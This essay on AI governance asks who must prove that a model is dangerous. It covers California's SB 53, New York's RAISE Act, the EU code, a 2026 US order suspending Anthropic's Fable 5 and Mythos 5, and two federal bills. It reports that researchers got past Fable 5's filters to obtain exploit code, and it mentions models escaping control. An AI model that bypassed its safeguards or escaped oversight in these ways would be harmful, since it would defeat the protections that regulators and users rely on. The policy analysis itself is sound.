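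A quiet period is much better evidence about common kinds of misuse than about rare ones. If a model raised the yearly chance of a major outbreak from 0.2 to 1 percent, the chance of six months passing without one would still be above 99 percent. So a developer could learn about fraud or hacking from a quiet period, but would need trials and tests of its safeguards to learn about biological weapons.

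### How a staged burden could fail

A developer can try to stay below the point where its duties increase. If the burden shifts only when a trial finds a statistically significant effect, the developer benefits from a small trial that is likely to miss a real effect. If the burden shifts unless the developer rules out a doubling, a small trial hurts the developer and gives it a reason to pay for a larger one. The second rule is therefore harder to game, but it shifts the burden for more harmless models.

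Developers could also split a large improvement into many small updates, each below the level that requires new tests. Tse and colleagues would require retesting of the affected parts after any material change to the training data or methods, the model's design, its use of tools, or how the company releases it. Someone still has to decide which changes are material, and an outside body has less reason than the developer to call a change minor.

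The people who set the thresholds may benefit from where they are set. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk a political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Companies that sell hosted models gain if regulators burden open ones, Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Z.AI publishes open models. None of them should set the thresholds alone, though their interests don't make their arguments wrong. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* would likewise have governments set the acceptable levels and developers prove that they meet them, which works only if governments employ people who can check the proof.

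Governments have commercial and strategic interests too. In a joint November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the risks were rising as the models became more capable. Its first group of recommendations was to build an American alternative. A government with that aim might be tempted to choose tests that foreign models fail. Publishing the thresholds before testing any particular model, and applying them to domestic and foreign models alike, would make this harder.

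The most difficult problem is speed, because a model family could go from no ability to a dangerous level of ability before researchers finish studying the versions in between. METR suggests that, if decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting a new group of novices as each model appears. This would shorten the delay, but each group would still need weeks in the laboratory.

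A regulator can partly make up for slow trials by letting quick tests trigger the duty to prepare safeguards, and by treating a hosted release as provisional until a trial of that model or a close predecessor produces a result. The regulator also has to set a deadline and say what happens if no result arrives by then. Otherwise the developer can sell a provisional model until its successor replaces it, without anyone having to prove anything. Weights can't be published provisionally, so a developer that can't wait for a trial would have to keep the model on its own servers.

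## How laws and bills assign the burden

Few laws settle what happens to an AI model when the evidence about its misuse is inconclusive. American states have mostly required developers to publish evidence, which is a burden of production, without specifying who must be convinced by it. Two federal proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a release, but they differ on whom the government must persuade and when.

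### California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* described these last two provisions while the bill was pending.

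Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and standard of proof, and can release a model without anyone's approval. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its framework or makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but has to prove the violation. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it expected the law to formalise what leading companies already did voluntarily. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, so the law would not prevent a developer from dropping a promise to pause, as Anthropic later did.

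SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A cyberattack that a hacker personally directs with help from AI falls outside the definition.

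California's definition specifies how bad the harm must be but not how likely. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which also uses a figure of 50 deaths, pairs it with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. California's only standard for likelihood is the word "material", which developers are the first to interpret. The definition also counts only harm from a single incident, so it leaves out harm that accumulates over many. In the South Korean attacks, criminals used the AI hacking program Artex to take the data of about 67,000 people. Losses would have had to average about $15,000 a person to reach $1 billion, and a hundred similar attacks on different targets would probably count as separate incidents.

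New York came closer to setting a standard for release. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, and their amendments removed the prohibition. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the state would have to prove a violation, and developers can release a model by default. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same emphasis on published frameworks in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

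### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with weapons and cyberattacks. The EU's 2025 code of practice explains how they can do so. A provider that signs it must set criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

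The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code is voluntary and binds neither companies nor courts, although OpenAI and others have signed it. A provider that does not sign still has the burden of showing the European Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way.

European providers therefore have to justify a release, but at the time of release they mainly judge for themselves whether the justification is good enough. The code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so one provider might accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and another only 1 in a million, and both could follow the code if they gave good reasons.

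The Commission can evaluate a model after it goes on sale. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if it has a "serious and substantiated concern", and it can also ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. These enforcement powers began in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. The provider must supply evidence throughout, but once the model is on sale, the Commission must substantiate its case for intervening.

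### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The U.S. government had no comparable procedure in June 2026, when it forced two of the most capable AI models off the market. Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were versions of the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

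Amazon researchers found they could get around Fable 5's filters and have it identify software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. After learning of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the 12 June letter that required a licence for foreign users and led the company to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane.

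The Commerce Department did not publish the order, which became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The department often sends such confidential letters to restrict exports of computer chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

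The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power over emerging technologies essential to national security, and an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to military intelligence. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes this choice of rule as odd and questions whether a company that gives people access to a model has exported anything.

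Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor, known flaws. The American and British governments and private testers had helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases across the industry would essentially stop.

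Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak added little. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one. This is good evidence that the jailbreak added little marginal risk, but it does not answer Lutnick's concern about foreign intelligence services, which might have used the models for much harder tasks. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. However, Lutnick had offered no public evidence that diversion was likely, or that the risk was greater than with rival models.

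The government lifted its controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again after determining that appropriate safeguards were in place. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government more access to future models before release and to dedicate a team to joint research. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls that day and announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

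### Deciding without a public standard

Anthropic bore the burden of persuasion for 18 days, and its models stayed restricted until it convinced the Commerce Department. Nobody had published what Anthropic had to prove or how strong the proof had to be. The department may have wanted one particular technique blocked, better safeguards generally, or more influence over future releases, and Anthropic offered all three.

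Both sides can claim the outcome proved them right. The government can point to a stronger filter that Anthropic might not have built otherwise. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong, which suggests the suspension was unnecessary. An outsider could not decide between them without knowing how much risk the government was willing to accept and whether the risk under the old safeguards exceeded that level.

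Other developers learned little about how to avoid a similar order. A company whose model has a narrow jailbreak cannot tell whether to expect a letter from Commerce, or whether blocking 99 percent of attempts would be enough. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. A published standard would at least have let people check whether officials treated similar models alike.

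The government may have had intelligence that it could not disclose. That would be a good reason to keep the evidence secret, but officials can publish a standard for how likely and serious a danger must be without revealing what their spies have learned. A judge or an independent reviewer with security clearance could then apply that standard to the secret evidence.

Anthropic acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak lets users do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. This would make arguments about a particular jailbreak more precise. Someone would still have to decide what score justifies suspending a model, and that should be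 the government rather than the companies drafting the scale.

### Two proposals for stopping a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House in July 2026. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Neither bill had become law by early December, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

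Both proposals use California's figures (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and also require the risk to be imminent. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The table shows how the government could then stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the evidence | Developers and licensed evaluators. At a hearing, the Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order. | Developers and evaluators who certify themselves. Commerce must also make its own detailed case. |
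| Who must persuade whom | The Secretary must justify the order at a hearing within the department, if the developer asks for one. | Commerce must persuade a federal court before it can block the model. |
| How strong the case must be | "Adequate evidence" | The court decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. |
| What happens meanwhile | A provisional order can keep the model suspended for up to 45 days. | The model stays available until the court acts. |

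Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending a model after only a preliminary determination. The developer would get a chance to fix the problem first unless the Secretary decided the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. To keep the model suspended beyond the provisional period, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

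This schedule partly follows the cost-benefit view because it allows a short suspension on weaker evidence than a long one. But the bill does not define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". The Secretary would also judge whether their own evidence was adequate, much as AI companies judge their own models under their voluntary policies. Apart from constitutional claims, a developer could go to court only after a final order, and the court could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

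Who reviews the evidence could therefore matter more than how the standard is worded. Suppose that after another trial like Active Site's, the Secretary believes there is a 28 percent chance that a model doubles novices' success, and believes that a doubling would create an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary might call that adequate evidence, and a court would ask only whether the decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would consider the question afresh. If the judge applied the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not", the model would stay on sale.

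The FRONTIER Act has a different test for routine oversight. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, based on the likelihood and size of each. If the model failed this test, the developer would have to respond with a corrective action plan. The test would write the cost-benefit view into law, and evaluators, like anyone else attempting the calculation, would have few reliable probabilities to use.

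### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

Critics called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. On the cost-benefit view, this omission is a serious defect, because a judge who considers only the harm of wrongly blocking a model will demand too much evidence.

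Calvin also thought the draft would probably make court orders against a model harder to get than under existing law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as SB 53 and RAISE, but it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. If they did, Commerce would have weaker evidence to take to a court that already gave it no deference. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

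*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement defending the draft from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that the government never used the power when it was needed. Cimino compared the proposed procedure to how courts handle urgent dangers in workplaces and from chemicals.

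After the June order, it is reasonable for Anthropic to fear abuse and want an independent judge. Mowshowitz accepts that abuse is a danger but would have the government take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thinks the comparison with workplaces fails because mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible. He also points out that the government may depend on a developer-chosen evaluator to see what is happening inside the company.

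A law could combine these positions. The government could suspend a hosted model at once, but the suspension would end within days unless the government persuaded an independent court to extend it. Similarly, a temporary restraining order that a U.S. federal court issues without notice normally expires after 14 days. Developers would get an independent review sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, and a dangerous model would not stay on sale while awaiting a full hearing.

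Anthropic promised firmer changes on state law than on the burden of proof. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the bill's wording on state powers "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino wanted to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Cimino also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the harm threshold, which Anthropic had taken from California law, but offered only to continue the discussion about the court's standard.

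### How the proposals would have handled the June case

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could still have suspended Fable 5 on the day of the letter, but he would have had to describe what created the danger, give a preliminary basis for the order, and state what would end it. Anthropic could have demanded the evidence and a hearing, although the actual suspension ended before his 30-day deadline to decide would have passed. Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would have stayed on sale while Commerce argued its case. If the evidence was no stronger than Anthropic described, Commerce would probably have lost.

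Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same, might have been less effective under the FRONTIER Act. The bill excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not use that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the weapons part of the definition covers only assistance that is not "publicly available", so the developer could still argue that the rival's help was publicly available. Congress would do well to settle whether a company can answer evidence of danger by showing that its competitors sell equally dangerous models.

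Neither proposal would necessarily have prevented the order. The FRONTIER Act would be the only route for federal restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick cited a different concern, the diversion of technology to foreign military intelligence. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls. A government that could not meet the new standard might therefore use export controls to restrict the same model, unless Congress also decided when those controls apply to AI.

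### What "imminent" means for a forecast

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Whether the *risk* or the *attack* has to be imminent matters a lot, because evidence about biological misuse consists mostly of experiments and forecasts. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a major outbreak by 0.4 percentage points. The added risk would be present as soon as people could use the model, even if no outbreak followed for decades. If only the risk has to be imminent, the word "imminent" excludes very little, and a credible forecast might be enough for an order.

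If a judge instead asked whether an attack was imminent, almost no forecast of biological misuse could justify action until someone was preparing an attack, and the authorities might never learn of the preparations. Anthropic's draft seems more open to this reading because it would require an "imminent threat" of the deaths or damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

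American courts have met the same problem in environmental law. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated soil, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a danger is imminent only if the threat exists now, even if its effects will be felt later. Courts might read an AI statute the same way, but developers and regulators would have to wait for a lawsuit to find out.

The workplace law that Cimino mentioned defines imminence more usefully. It treats a danger as imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. Ordinary enforcement would often be fast enough for a hosted model, though a cyberattack already under way might leave no time. It would not be fast enough for weights that a developer is about to publish, since nobody can recall them afterward. The government could reasonably treat the danger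 from those weights as imminent just before publication, even if nobody expected an attack for years, but it would still need evidence that the model made an attack materially more likely.
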